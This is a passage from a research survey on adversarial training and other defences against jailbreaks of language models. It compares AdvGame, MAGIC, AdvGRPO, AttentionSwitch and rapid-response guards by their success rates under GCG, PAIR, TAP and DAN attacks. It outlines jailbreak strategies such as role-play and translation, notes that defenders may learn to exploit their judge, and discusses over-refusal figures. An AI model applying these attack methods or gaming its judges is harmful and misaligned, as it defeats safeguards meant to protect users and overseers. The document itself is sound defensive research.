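This stronger proof doesn't use the attacker. It shows that a defender that gives the best possible answer to every prompt gives a safe answer to every prompt, which is nearly true by definition. Paulus and colleagues likewise note that the ideal defender in their game does not depend on the attacker. In practice, the attacker matters because it determines which prompts the defender trains on, and the theorems don't cover how well that training carries over to other prompts.

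The proofs also assume that the attacker can choose any string, but a trained attacker is a language model that is far more likely to write some strings than others. If it has practically no chance of writing a GCG suffix, it can't switch to one when that would increase its reward. Liu and colleagues' guarantee then covers only the prompts that the attacker can produce, so it doesn't rule out a harmful answer to a GCG suffix.

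AdvGame makes this limit part of the game by penalising an attacker that strays from the model it started as. The ideal attacker is

$$\rho^*(x) \;\propto\; \rho_0(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta},$$

where ρ<sub>0</sub>(*x*) is the starting model's probability of writing prompt *x*, *R*(*x*) is the prompt's average reward, and β is 0.1. Under plain Llama 2, a typical GCG suffix of 20 tokens was about 10⁷⁷ times less likely than a readable one from AdvPrompter. If the same gap held for AdvGame's starting model, the GCG suffix would need a reward 17.7 points higher to become equally likely. In AdvGame's model of preferences, the judge would have to favour the GCG suffix's result by odds of about 50 million to one.

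MAGIC has no such penalty, but its attacker learns only from prompts it has written, and it will almost never write a GCG suffix by chance. Both teams also concede that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. Liu and colleagues call reaching one challenging in practice, and Wen and colleagues say computing one is generally intractable for large models.

### How AdvGame works

In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker when the defender gives a helpful answer to a harmful seed or deflects a harmless one, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. The game isn't zero-sum, because a zero-sum game would also reward the attacker when a strange prompt made the defender produce gibberish. Gibberish neither helps nor safely declines, so the defender would lose and the attacker would win. The attacker could then learn to confuse the defender.

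Deflection here means engaging with the user and offering safe, related information. Under the judge's instructions, a plain refusal scores only three to five points out of ten.

For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts, and a faithfulness judge rejects any that change the seed's meaning. The defender answers each remaining prompt twice. A judge sees both answers to a prompt side by side and picks the better one, because language models compare two answers more reliably than they score one alone. The defender's loss is then

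$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where *y*<sub>w</sub> is the winning answer, *y*<sub>l</sub> is the losing one, π<sub>0</sub> is the original defender, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between zero and one. The loss falls as the winning answer becomes more likely relative to the losing one than it was at the start. This is online direct preference optimisation (DPO). The attacker has a matching loss over its two prompts, which the judge compares by the defender's better answer to each.

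During training, the attacker and defender generate prompts and answers using running averages of their weights over recent updates, not their latest weights. This keeps either model from adjusting too much to the other's last change. The averaged versions are also the final models.

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as defenders. Llama refused to write attacks, so they used a version with its refusals removed as the attacker. Each run took up to 48 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or up to 768 GPU-hours. R2D2 took 128 GPU-hours on older A100s, so training still takes a lot of compute when a learning attacker replaces gradient search.

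They then removed one component at a time from the Qwen version. The table gives success rates for three sets of saved jailbreaks: HarmBench's adversarial prompts, a harmful subset of WildJailbreak, and hand-written "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
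| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No weight averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker contributed least. The fixed attacker had learned only to write in the required format, not to jailbreak, yet training against it produced most of the improvement on all three sets. Weight averaging and side-by-side judging mattered much more. With separate scores instead of side-by-side judging, training rewards looked better but benchmark results got worse. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to exploit the judge, although the rewards being compared came from different judges.

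### AdvGame under fresh attacks

Paulus and colleagues ran PAIR, TAP and GCG directly on the defended models, so the GCG suffixes were fitted to the defended weights. They used HarmBench's default settings, but the paper doesn't state the number of GCG steps. The last column gives the success rate of AdvGame's own attacker, with ten prompts per request.

| Target | Training | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
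|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| | AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 15.9% |
| | AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 9.7% |

AdvGame cut PAIR's success rate by about 80% on both models, but GCG still succeeded on about a quarter of the requests, so training against a learning attacker still left the models vulnerable to white-box search. AdvGame was far more robust than Self-RedTeam to the readable prompts of PAIR and TAP, but no more robust to GCG's gradient search.

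Still, GCG's success rate fell by 59% on Qwen and 43% on Llama, and neither defender had trained on anything like a GCG suffix. One likely reason, as with DAT's generated prompts, is that the defenders learned to refuse more plain harmful requests. Without any attack, the success rate on HarmBench fell from 11.9% to 3.1% on Qwen and from 15.3% to 3.1% on Llama.

Like CHASE, another version of AdvGame used GRPO, which needs a numerical score for each answer. It lowered GCG's success rate on Llama to 9.4%. But the trained model answered only 45.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which imitate the form of jailbreaks, compared with 98.8% for the original model, so much of the extra protection may be over-refusal.

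The main version did better on harmless requests. The share of XSTest's harmless prompts it answered fell slightly on Qwen, from 82.4% to 81.2%, and rose on Llama, from 84.4% to 88.0%. DAT had lowered this share by 20 to 29 points on the two models it trained. Training on harmless seeds rewritten to look suspicious probably helps, because the defender can't win by reacting to style alone. On WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, however, Llama's rate fell to 69.9%, compared with 94.4% for Qwen, whose rate also fell. Paulus and colleagues attribute Llama's result to a weaker attacker, which produced too narrow a range of suspicious-looking harmless prompts during training.

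The result for AdvGame's own attacker is the easiest to overrate because, as Paulus and colleagues write, the defender trained against that attacker and is expected to resist it. They tested both models from the same training step. They did not freeze the defender and keep training the attacker against it, as the AdvPrompter experiment did. That test would show how much of the defender's resistance lasts. If the game had come close to an equilibrium, the attacker should gain little from the extra training.

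### MAGIC: taking turns

In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues gave the attacker a stronger start by first fine-tuning it on 8,800 harmful rewrites covering 20 strategies, such as role-play, appeals to authority and translation. Each rewrite came with a written chain of reasoning. They also included 20,000 harmless requests rewritten to look suspicious. The attacker later combined strategies that the examples had shown only separately, for instance by putting a request into a role-play and then translating it into French.

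The two models then take turns training with GRPO, switching every 15 steps, with one frozen while the other trains. The game is zero-sum, except that the attacker earns a bonus for correct formatting. The defender gains 1 point for a safe answer and loses 1 for an unsafe one. It also gains half a point if it was right to refuse or answer, and loses half a point if it was wrong. The safety and refusal labels come from Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier.

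To test the defenders, Wen and colleagues ran five attacks on 320 HarmBench requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The configuration lists the defended model as the target, so GCG ran a new search using that model's weights. But it ran only 50 steps of 128 candidates, or 6,400 prompts per request, one fortieth as many as the original GCG attack. It also aimed for the same generic opening to the model's reply every time, instead of one that repeated the request.

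The next table compares the success rates of GCG and the plain request for every defence tested. SmoothLLM and Self-Eval leave the model's weights unchanged. SmoothLLM runs the model on several randomly altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote, and Self-Eval asks the model whether its own answer is harmful.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B: plain | Qwen2.5-7B: GCG | Llama-3.1-8B: plain | Llama-3.1-8B: GCG | Qwen2.5-14B: plain | Qwen2.5-14B: GCG |
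|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 43.9% | 26.7% | 20.6% | 17.8% | 44.7% |
| Self-Eval | 24.1% | 28.8% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 15.6% | 20.9% |
| SmoothLLM | 19.4% | 20.0% | 20.3% | 11.9% | 9.1% | 17.2% |
| Self-RedTeam | 19.4% | 22.5% | Not tested | Not tested | 11.3% | 35.9% |
| MAGIC | 13.4% | 11.3% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 6.3% | 22.8% |

On Llama, GCG succeeded less often than the plain request even without a defence, so this search was too weak to show how well any defence on that model resists GCG. MAGIC's best result, 11.3% on Qwen2.5-7B, has the same problem, because an attacker would have succeeded slightly more often without the suffix. The search did work on Qwen2.5-14B, where it raised the success rate against MAGIC from 6.3% to 22.8%. SmoothLLM and Self-Eval had lower rates under GCG on that model, but the paper doesn't report whether the attack took their extra steps into account.

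The other four attacks write readable prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC lowered PAIR's success rate from 44.4% to 25.3%, TAP's from 63.8% to 35.6%, and the genetic AutoDAN's from 47.8% to 24.4%. The success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of strategies as it attacks, fell only from 75.0% to 54.7%. These attacks were also short, with PAIR and TAP limited to three rounds.

AdvGame seems to resist PAIR and TAP better than MAGIC does, although the two papers used different judges and settings. Both tested the released Self-RedTeam version of Qwen2.5-7B and got similar results: 37.2% and 31.9% with PAIR, and 40.3% and 40.0% with TAP. The test set-up alone therefore probably doesn't explain the gap between AdvGame's 7.2% and MAGIC's 25.3% under PAIR.

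MAGIC's measured results depend heavily on the judge. Plain HarmBench requests succeeded against the undefended Qwen2.5-7B 24.1% of the time as judged by Qwen3Guard and 25.6% as judged by GPT-4o. Against the MAGIC-trained version, the reported rates were 1.9% and 13.4%. Wen and colleagues attribute such differences to GPT-4o's finer scale. But Qwen3Guard also supplied the training rewards, so the defender may have learned to give answers that Qwen3Guard wrongly classifies as safe.

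#### When the attacker stops winning

Wen and colleagues also compared MAGIC's attacker with an untrained Qwen2.5-7B, having each rewrite 600 harmful requests once. Against the original model, MAGIC's attacker succeeded on 58.0% of requests and the untrained one on 37.3%. Against the MAGIC defender it had trained with, MAGIC's attacker no longer did better than the untrained one, succeeding on 9.0% compared with 10.5%.

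MAGIC describes the late stage of training as an equilibrium, and it would look like one within the game, since the attacker can't find a better strategy. Yet AutoDAN-Turbo got harmful answers from the same defender on more than half of the HarmBench requests. It had many tries and a different set of requests, so its success rate isn't directly comparable with that of MAGIC's attacker, but MAGIC's attacker had evidently missed plenty of readable jailbreaks.

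### AdvGRPO and its learning curves

AdvGRPO comes from Microsoft. Paulus and colleagues had found GRPO unstable in AdvGame, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports three changes meant to make it work. First, the attacker trains alone before the game begins. Second, the two models then take turns of ten steps each. Third, AdvGRPO puts the attacker's scores, one for the harm in the defender's answer and another for the quality of the attacker's prompt, on a common scale before adding them. Otherwise, if one score ranged from 0 to 1 and another only from 0.4 to 0.5, their sum would mostly follow the first.

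When a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a Qwen2.5-7B defender train together, the attacker wins easily at first. The defender's safety score then rises and the attacker's reward falls. Both fluctuate as the models adapt to each other, then level off after about 500 steps. The defender's helpfulness on harmless requests stays high throughout.

When the attacker's success rate levels off, the defender may have become safe, or the attacker may have stopped finding new kinds of attack. The second is likely here, since the attacker used only a few framings, mostly thrillers and crime novels. Further training risked fitting the defender to those framings, so the researchers kept the version from when the success rate levelled off. DAN jailbreaks, which look quite different, still succeeded 24.0% of the time, compared with 39.3% before training.

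An ablation removed each of the three changes in turn, with three runs per version. Saved WildJailbreak attacks succeeded on 21.8% of attempts with the full method, 22.9% when the models switched after every step, 30.4% without the separate scaling of rewards, and 32.1% without the attacker's head start. The last two versions had standard deviations of 15 and 17 points between runs, which is too much variation to establish a difference from three runs. Giving the attacker a head start still makes sense. When both models start untrained, the defender soon dominates because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones.

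A stronger attacker also seems to help. The defender's rate on WildJailbreak was 31.7% when trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker and 21.2% against a 14-billion-parameter one, though each figure comes from a single run. The defender trained against the larger attacker also answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, 88.8% compared with 95.6%.

The defender's safety scores all come from fixed sets of prompts. HarmBench's adversarial set includes GCG suffixes and PAIR prompts, but these were optimized against other models. The paper reports no GCG, PAIR or TAP attacks run directly on the defender, so its results don't show how well the defender would resist an attacker who adapts to it, with or without gradients. The same project also trained multi-turn attackers that jailbroke GPT-4.1 on about 90% of requests, but it reports no tests of them against the co-trained defenders.

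### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

AdvGame and MAGIC each test a version with a fixed attacker, with opposite results. The last column below gives the share of WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered.

| Method and defender | Attacker during training | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN jailbreaks | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 16.6% | 15.0% | Not reported |
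| | Learning | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 12.7% | 5.0% | 91.6% |
| | Learning | 19.8% | 4.3% | 96.8% |
| MAGIC, Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed | 2.8% | 3.3% | 68.0% |
| | Learning | 28.1% | 1.7% | 95.6% |

The learning attacker produced a safer defender in AdvGame, but in MAGIC it produced one that complied with more of the WildJailbreak attacks and refused far fewer harmless prompts. The last figure for WildJailbreak attacks is uncertain, because MAGIC's main results give 14.7% for what appears to be the same model. MAGIC's fixed attacker had already learned 20 strategies, while AdvGame's had learned only a format, so AdvGame's had more room to improve with further training.

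Neither result settles which kind of attacker gives better protection, because the models weren't compared at equal over-refusal. Another MAGIC experiment shows that testing only on saved jailbreaks can be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the same rewards but no attacker, using only plain requests. HarmBench's saved attacks succeeded against this model 2.9% of the time, compared with 5.5% for full MAGIC. But the model answered only 49.6% of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. It had apparently learned to refuse anything phrased oddly, which is enough to do well on a set of saved attacks.

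Training against a learning opponent may help the attacker more than the defender. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker facing a fixed defender drifted towards a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns. In Self-RedTeam, where the defender also learns, the attacks were 17.8% more varied in meaning. Active Attacks also updates its target to keep the attacks varied.

OpenAI ran the largest experiment of this kind, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). The company trained an attacker against a varied population of defenders that were learning at the same time, using about as much compute as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. The variety keeps the attacker from specialising in one defender's quirks. Defenders trained against learning attackers were the most robust on held-out tests, which supports AdvGame's finding at a much larger scale. These tests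 covered direct prompt injection, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, so the result may not carry over to requests for harmful content.

OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, but Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved". GPT-Red is a black-box attacker that sends a limited number of queries and often has access to the defender's token probabilities, but never to its gradients. Wallace and colleagues regard searching for adversarial suffixes as a distinct and complementary approach.

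## Attacks of a kind left out of training

GPT-Red and the other learning attackers can prepare a defender only for the attacks they generate, and somebody may later invent a method unlike any of them. Researchers can simulate this by leaving a whole family of attacks out of training and then testing on it. The cross-generator tables report small tests of this kind, but most of their generators produce similar readable prompts, so a defence can do well on them and still be vulnerable to a method that works differently.

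### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers studying image classifiers ran into this problem years earlier. The attacker changes a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, and a limit on the change defines each family of attacks. The most common limit, ℓ∞, lets the attacker change every pixel, but only by a tiny amount. Another, ℓ1, limits the total change over all pixels, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot.

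Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained classifiers against one type of perturbation and attacked them with another. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy under attack on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Trained against | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack | Accuracy under ℓ1 attack | Under whichever attack works |
|---|---|---|---|
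| Nothing | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Training against ℓ1 attacks protected much better against ℓ∞ attacks than the reverse. In some cases, protection carried over even less. A classifier trained against small rotations and shifts had 0.0% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack. On handwritten digits, a classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored 91.1% under ℓ∞ but 12.1% under ℓ1, about the same as an undefended classifier's 12.4%.

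Training against several families of attack helped, but including each one somewhat reduced protection against the others. An attacker could also combine attacks from different families. A classifier trained against both ℓ∞ changes and rotations had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one or the other for each picture, and 56.0% when the attacker could mix a weaker version of each.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some tasks, robustness to one family of attacks unavoidably conflicts with robustness to another. In their example, each input is labelled +1 or −1 and has one strong feature that usually matches the label and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with it. The ℓ∞ attack can reverse all the weak features but not the strong one, and the ℓ1 attack can reverse the strong one but not all the weak ones. Suppose the ℓ∞ attack reverses the weak features of an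 input labelled +1, and the ℓ1 attack reverses the strong feature of an input labelled −1. Both inputs now have a strong feature that indicates +1 and weak features that indicate −1. The classifier can't distinguish them, so any answer is right for one and wrong for the other, and its accuracy averaged over the two attacks can't exceed 50%.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a standard test from six attacks that defenders were asked not to train on, including simulated fog, simulated snow and distortions of the JPEG encoding. Since some attacks are stronger than others, they scored a model *M* against each attack *A* relative to what training on that attack could achieve:

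$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)} .$$

Acc is the model's accuracy when the attack may distort the picture by up to ε<sub>k</sub>, and ATA is the best accuracy that any model trained against the same attack reached at that distortion limit. A score of 100 therefore means that the model does as well as the best models trained against the attack.

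An ordinary classifier scored 7.3 against ℓ∞ attacks and averaged 14.0 against the six unforeseen ones. Training against ℓ∞ attacks raised these scores to 89.1 and 37.5. When Kang and colleagues allowed only a quarter of the distortion during training, the scores were 72.1 and 42.3. So training with the larger distortion gained 17 points against ℓ∞ attacks and lost about five against the unforeseen ones, though it still protected against them far better than no adversarial training.

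Some of this applies to jailbreaks. R2D2's protection is uneven in much the same way as that of the ℓ∞-trained classifiers, strong against GCG and weak against TAP. A developer who tuned R2D2 on GCG's success rate alone could have made the same mistake as one who tuned a classifier on ℓ∞ accuracy.

The proof doesn't apply to jailbreaks, because a model should refuse a harmful request whatever the attack. Resisting GCG never requires giving in to role-play, and a model that refused everything would resist both. The trade-off is instead with harmless requests, which most of the methods so far have made models worse at answering. Another difference is that the image classifiers had to learn their task and its robust features together, whereas a chat model has usually learned to recognise and refuse harmful requests before anyone adds a defence. A defence for text may therefore only need to make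 that existing ability more reliable, which might also work against attacks left out of training.

### AttentionSwitch: one kind of training prompt at a time

The best evidence for this more hopeful view comes from Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*. Their defence leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts some of its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. It multiplies the output of a chosen head by

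$$\alpha = \exp\!\left[\log 5 \cdot \tanh\!\left(\frac{\tilde q^{\top} w}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)\right].$$

Here *q̃* is the head's query (the vector it uses to find relevant earlier tokens), scaled to a standard size, and *d* is the query's length. Training sets *w* and *b* separately for each head. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, α lies between one fifth and five, so the defence can only scale a head's contribution up or down. α depends on the prompt because the query does. The method adjusts 20% of the heads, which it chooses during the same training that sets *w* and *b*. It acts only while the model reads the prompt, not while the model writes the answer.

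Obidov and colleagues trained on only 15 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 15 harmless prompts paired with the original model's answers. Training took about a minute on average. In the main version, the harmful prompts came equally from plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts. They then trained three more versions, each with harmful prompts from only one of these sources, and tested every version on 235 prompts of each of nine kinds.

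The next table gives rejection rates averaged over five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Higher is better except in the last column, which shows how many of XSTest's harmless prompts the models refused.

| Harmful training prompts | Plain requests | Human-written | GCG | PAIR | All nine kinds | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 90.4% | 57.2% | 69.5% | 48.9% | 71.2% | 8.6% |
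| Plain requests only | 99.3% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 93.8% | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Human-written only | 99.8% | 98.9% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| GCG only | 99.1% | 93.7% | 98.1% | 92.3% | 97.2% | 11.4% |
| All three | 99.7% | 88.7% | 97.6% | 92.3% | 96.6% | 10.1% |

The version trained only on plain requests rejected 96.44% of all prompts, and the version trained on three kinds of prompt rejected 96.58%, so the defence did not need to see each kind of attack in training. The GCG-only version rejected 97.18% and did well against human-written jailbreaks, which look nothing like GCG suffixes. The three-kind version did worst on human-written jailbreaks, even though five of its training prompts were of that kind. With so few training examples, the particular prompts may matter more than their kind, and I would not draw conclusions from differences of a point or two between the versions.

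A plausible explanation is that these models already recognise most harmful requests, and that very different attacks succeed by weakening the same internal signal, as Yu and colleagues found with the refusal feature behind ReFAT. Strengthening that signal could then help against all of them, whichever prompts the defence was trained on. AttentionSwitch's small size may also help. It has only tens of thousands of trainable parameters, compared with the model's billions, so it has little room to memorise the style of one attack.

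The small increase in over-refusal is more interesting than the rejection rates, because almost any damage to a model will raise its rejection rate. Obidov and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights on the 30 examples from the main version. The resulting models rejected 96.1% of the attacks, but they gave helpful answers to only a quarter of ordinary harmless requests, and four of the five scored about as well as guessing on MMLU.

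### Were the GCG prompts saved or fresh?

The test was less varied than an average over nine kinds of prompt suggests. Six of the nine, including GCG itself, add strings found by gradient search, so five of the "unseen" attacks for the GCG-only version are closely related to the one it trained on. Some of the nine also hardly worked as attacks. The undefended Llama-3.1-8B rejected 94.5% of plain requests and 97.4% of those with suffixes from Universal Adversarial Triggers.

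The GCG prompts in the main tests were almost certainly saved strings, though Obidov and colleagues don't say so directly. They also report adaptive attacks, in which GCG and PAIR searched against the defended model, for the version trained only on plain requests. That version therefore has two sets of figures, and they should roughly agree if the main tests also used fresh attacks.

| Model | GCG, undefended | GCG, defended, main test | GCG, defended, fresh | PAIR, undefended | PAIR, defended, main test | PAIR, defended, fresh |
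|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.6% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 71.5% | 98.3% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 58.3% | 92.8% | 71.5% | 37.9% | 84.7% | 72.3% |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 35.3% | 94.5% | 87.7% | 30.2% | 89.4% | 75.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71.9% | 95.3% | 90.2% | 47.2% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 91.5% | 97.4% | 97.0% | 57.9% | 97.4% | 89.4% |

The defence was weaker against fresh attacks than against the old prompts used in the main test. The defended DeepSeek-7B rejected 92.8% of the GCG prompts in the main test and 71.5% of the fresh ones. Across the five models, GCG's average success rate rose from 4.4% to 11.1% with fresh attacks, and PAIR's rose from 6.2% to 18.5%. The headline figure of 96.44% therefore measures resistance to old prompts, and the average for fresh attacks is 85.23%.

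Even so, training on 15 plain requests, with no jailbreaks in the training data, cut the success rates of both GCG and PAIR by a little under two thirds. Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 30.5% of requests and PAIR on 51.1%. In the MixAT experiments, training on paraphrases alone was less effective against GCG.

The fresh GCG search may have been weak, though. It succeeded on only 1.7% of requests to the defended Llama-3.1-8B, but the undefended model had already rejected nine tenths of the GCG prompts. In the AdvGame and MixAT experiments, GCG succeeded on 43% and 57.5% of requests to the same undefended model. The undefended models' results are also identical in the main and adaptive tests. Either the saved prompts came from searches on these same models, or the undefended models were never attacked with a new search, in which case their results aren't quite comparable with those of the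 defended models.

Obidov and colleagues ran fresh attacks only on the version trained on plain requests, so nobody knows whether the GCG-only version would have resisted a fresh GCG search better. Against saved strings, including GCG in training added about two and a half points. It could easily add more against a search that uses the defended model's gradients, because the plain-request version was weakest against that kind of search on DeepSeek-7B.

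Obidov and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the model's weights but can only send prompts to a copy that the defender runs. Someone running their own copy could avoid this defence by leaving out the scaling factors.

### Detecting a new attack and retraining

A developer can also accept that new attacks will get through and try to block each one soon after it appears. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Rapid Response*, using a guard that screens prompts before the target model sees them. They noted that attackers had publicly broken even the strongest defences within hours of release.

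Peng and colleagues' best method starts from one successful jailbreak for each strategy. A language model summarises the strategy and writes about 1,000 similar prompts for other harmful requests, a step they call proliferation. They then fine-tune the guard on these prompts together with harmless ones, and set its threshold so that it blocks no more harmless prompts than before.

Peng and colleagues used six black-box strategies, among them PAIR, requests written in a cipher, and long prompts full of examples in which a model complies. With one example of each, the updated guard cut the average success rate of new prompts from the same strategies by 99.6%, and that of altered versions of the strategies by 93.6%. For the cipher attack, the guard was trained on Caesar ciphers and character codes, then tested on Morse code. The average success rate over both tests was about 1.3% with the full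 set of generated variants, compared with 12% when the researchers repeated the one observed example instead.

These altered versions are closer to what the guard saw in training than an attack from a family left out of training would be. The guard had seen an example of each of the six strategies in the test, and Peng and colleagues didn't train it on five and test it on the sixth. None of the six uses gradients. The test prompts were also fixed, so no attacker searched for prompts that the updated guard would miss. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method might find ways to exploit it.

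Two years later, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese security firm Sangfor has used the idea on live traffic. Its system updates a small guard with 1.7 billion parameters. When staff confirm a new threat, they supply at least 30 examples, from which language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training prompts. The system checks these, keeps mostly those on which the current guard makes mistakes, and retrains from the base model on everything kept so far. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas the firm's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, in which the models writing the prompts weren't proficient enough.

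The guard was trained on one threat at a time, so its scores before each round show how well it handled a threat it had not yet trained on. Ming and colleagues measured F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed threats and false alarms. On requests disguised in mathematical symbols, the original guard scored 58.0. It scored 68.7 after five rounds on other threats and 97.0 after a round on this one. On role-play, four earlier rounds raised the score from 84.1 to 87.3, and a round on role-play itself raised it to 98.4. For this guard, training on other threats helped much less than training on the threat itself, though only some of the earlier rounds covered jailbreak techniques and the rest covered new kinds of harmful content. AttentionSwitch got the opposite result, which could be because its model could already refuse or because most of the prompts it had to reject were saved ones.

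The role-play round also shows how a defence can avoid the over-refusal seen in CHASE. The original guard caught nearly all the harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. After training on both harmful and harmless role-play prompts, it blocked under 2% of the harmless ones and still caught 98% of the harmful ones.

A new attack has to be noticed before a defence can be trained against it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) automates this by flagging prompts that look unlike its training data, then updating the guard on them. It needed a median of two update steps to reach its best defence rate against a new attack. Ming and colleagues tested it on their own threats and found that it never reacted to two new kinds of misinformation, because the requests were worded like ordinary traffic. In their own system, jailbreaks are found mostly by people, who collect techniques from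 customers, internal testing, recent papers and security forums.

*DARWIN* avoids the wait by having an attacker generate new strategies while its guard trains. *DARWIN* reports that the guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine benchmarks, more than any other guard tested, although this figure does not measure false alarms.

Peng and colleagues say a rapid response is good enough only when the developer can notice a jailbreak and fix it before it does much damage. This works best if misuse takes many exchanges, or if people try a new jailbreak on minor requests first. It works badly if one answer can cause great harm. It also fails against white-box attacks such as GCG, at least when a model's weights are public, because the developer can't watch attacks that people run on their own machines or update the copies they have downloaded.

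### Whether full robustness is possible

The case for rapid response rests on doubt that training can ever stop every attack. Shah and colleagues share this doubt, writing that "it might not be possible to train models to be totally robust". Their main evidence is that, after a decade and more than 9,000 papers, an attacker with white-box access can still easily find a picture that fools an image classifier. They also cite the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's point that nobody would know how to check whether a language model had become fully robust, because finding the worst prompt means solving a very hard search problem over discrete tokens.

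I find the second argument stronger than the first. Many clever people failed to solve a related problem with images, which is a good reason for pessimism but not a proof. Tramèr and Boneh warn that the simple tasks in such proofs "need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice". They suspect that classifiers are easy to fool because they learn superficial patterns, which better models might not do. Howe and colleagues' results on model size also give some reason for hope, since the attacker's advantage in compute shrank as models grew. Those results came from text classifiers and mostly from suffix attacks, so they are weak evidence of what happens when attackers can do anything they like.

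A model could trivially achieve full robustness by refusing every request, as Shah and colleagues note. The dispute is over how robust a model can be while remaining useful, and no result so far puts a firm limit on that. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) rejects the idea that this work has an end point and describes robustness as "an ongoing process of continuous improvement", in which better attacks and better defences both strengthen the system. On that view, failing to reach full robustness is not an argument against adversarial training, just as finding another software bug is not an argument against fixing the last one. But this view doesn't help a developer decide whether a model is safe enough to release now.

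Shah and colleagues advise combining training with other defences, such as monitoring and limits on who can use a model. If an attack had a 10% chance of getting past each of two independent defences, it would get past both 1% of the time. But if both defences failed on the same prompts, the second would add nothing. Shah and colleagues expect the failures of different monitoring techniques to overlap only partly, but say that research had not yet measured the benefit of combining them. More recently, Mia and colleagues found that extra defences on newer models may bring only marginal gains, which vary with the model and the attack, while increasing over-refusal and the computation required.

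## What a test with GCG can and cannot show

A suffix that breaks a model proves that the model has a weakness, but a failed GCG run shows only that one search, with particular settings, found nothing. Many papers still offer a low success rate under GCG as important evidence of robustness. Very low rates were reported for SecAlign and circuit breakers, two defences from 2024 that were not trained on GCG, and later tests found serious weaknesses in both.

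### SecAlign

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) protects against prompt injection by training a model to carry on with the user's task and treat any instruction planted in a document or web page as data. The training examples come from an ordinary collection of tasks and answers. Each example takes a task that came with some data and adds the instruction from another, randomly chosen task to the end of that data. The collection already contained an answer to each task, so nobody had to write or label anything. The model learns to prefer the answer to the original task over the answer to the added one. In a tenth of the examples, a ready-made answer to the original task comes before the planted instruction, as if the model had already finished.

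SecAlign trains the model with direct preference optimisation, as AdvGame does for its defender. StruQ, an earlier defence, trained the model only to give the right answer. Chen and colleagues argue that this does little to make the wrong answer unlikely, because so many answers are possible. On Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the wrong answer to about −140, and SecAlign to about −300. Chen and colleagues left GCG out of SecAlign's training because they estimated that including it would take thousands of GPU-hours.

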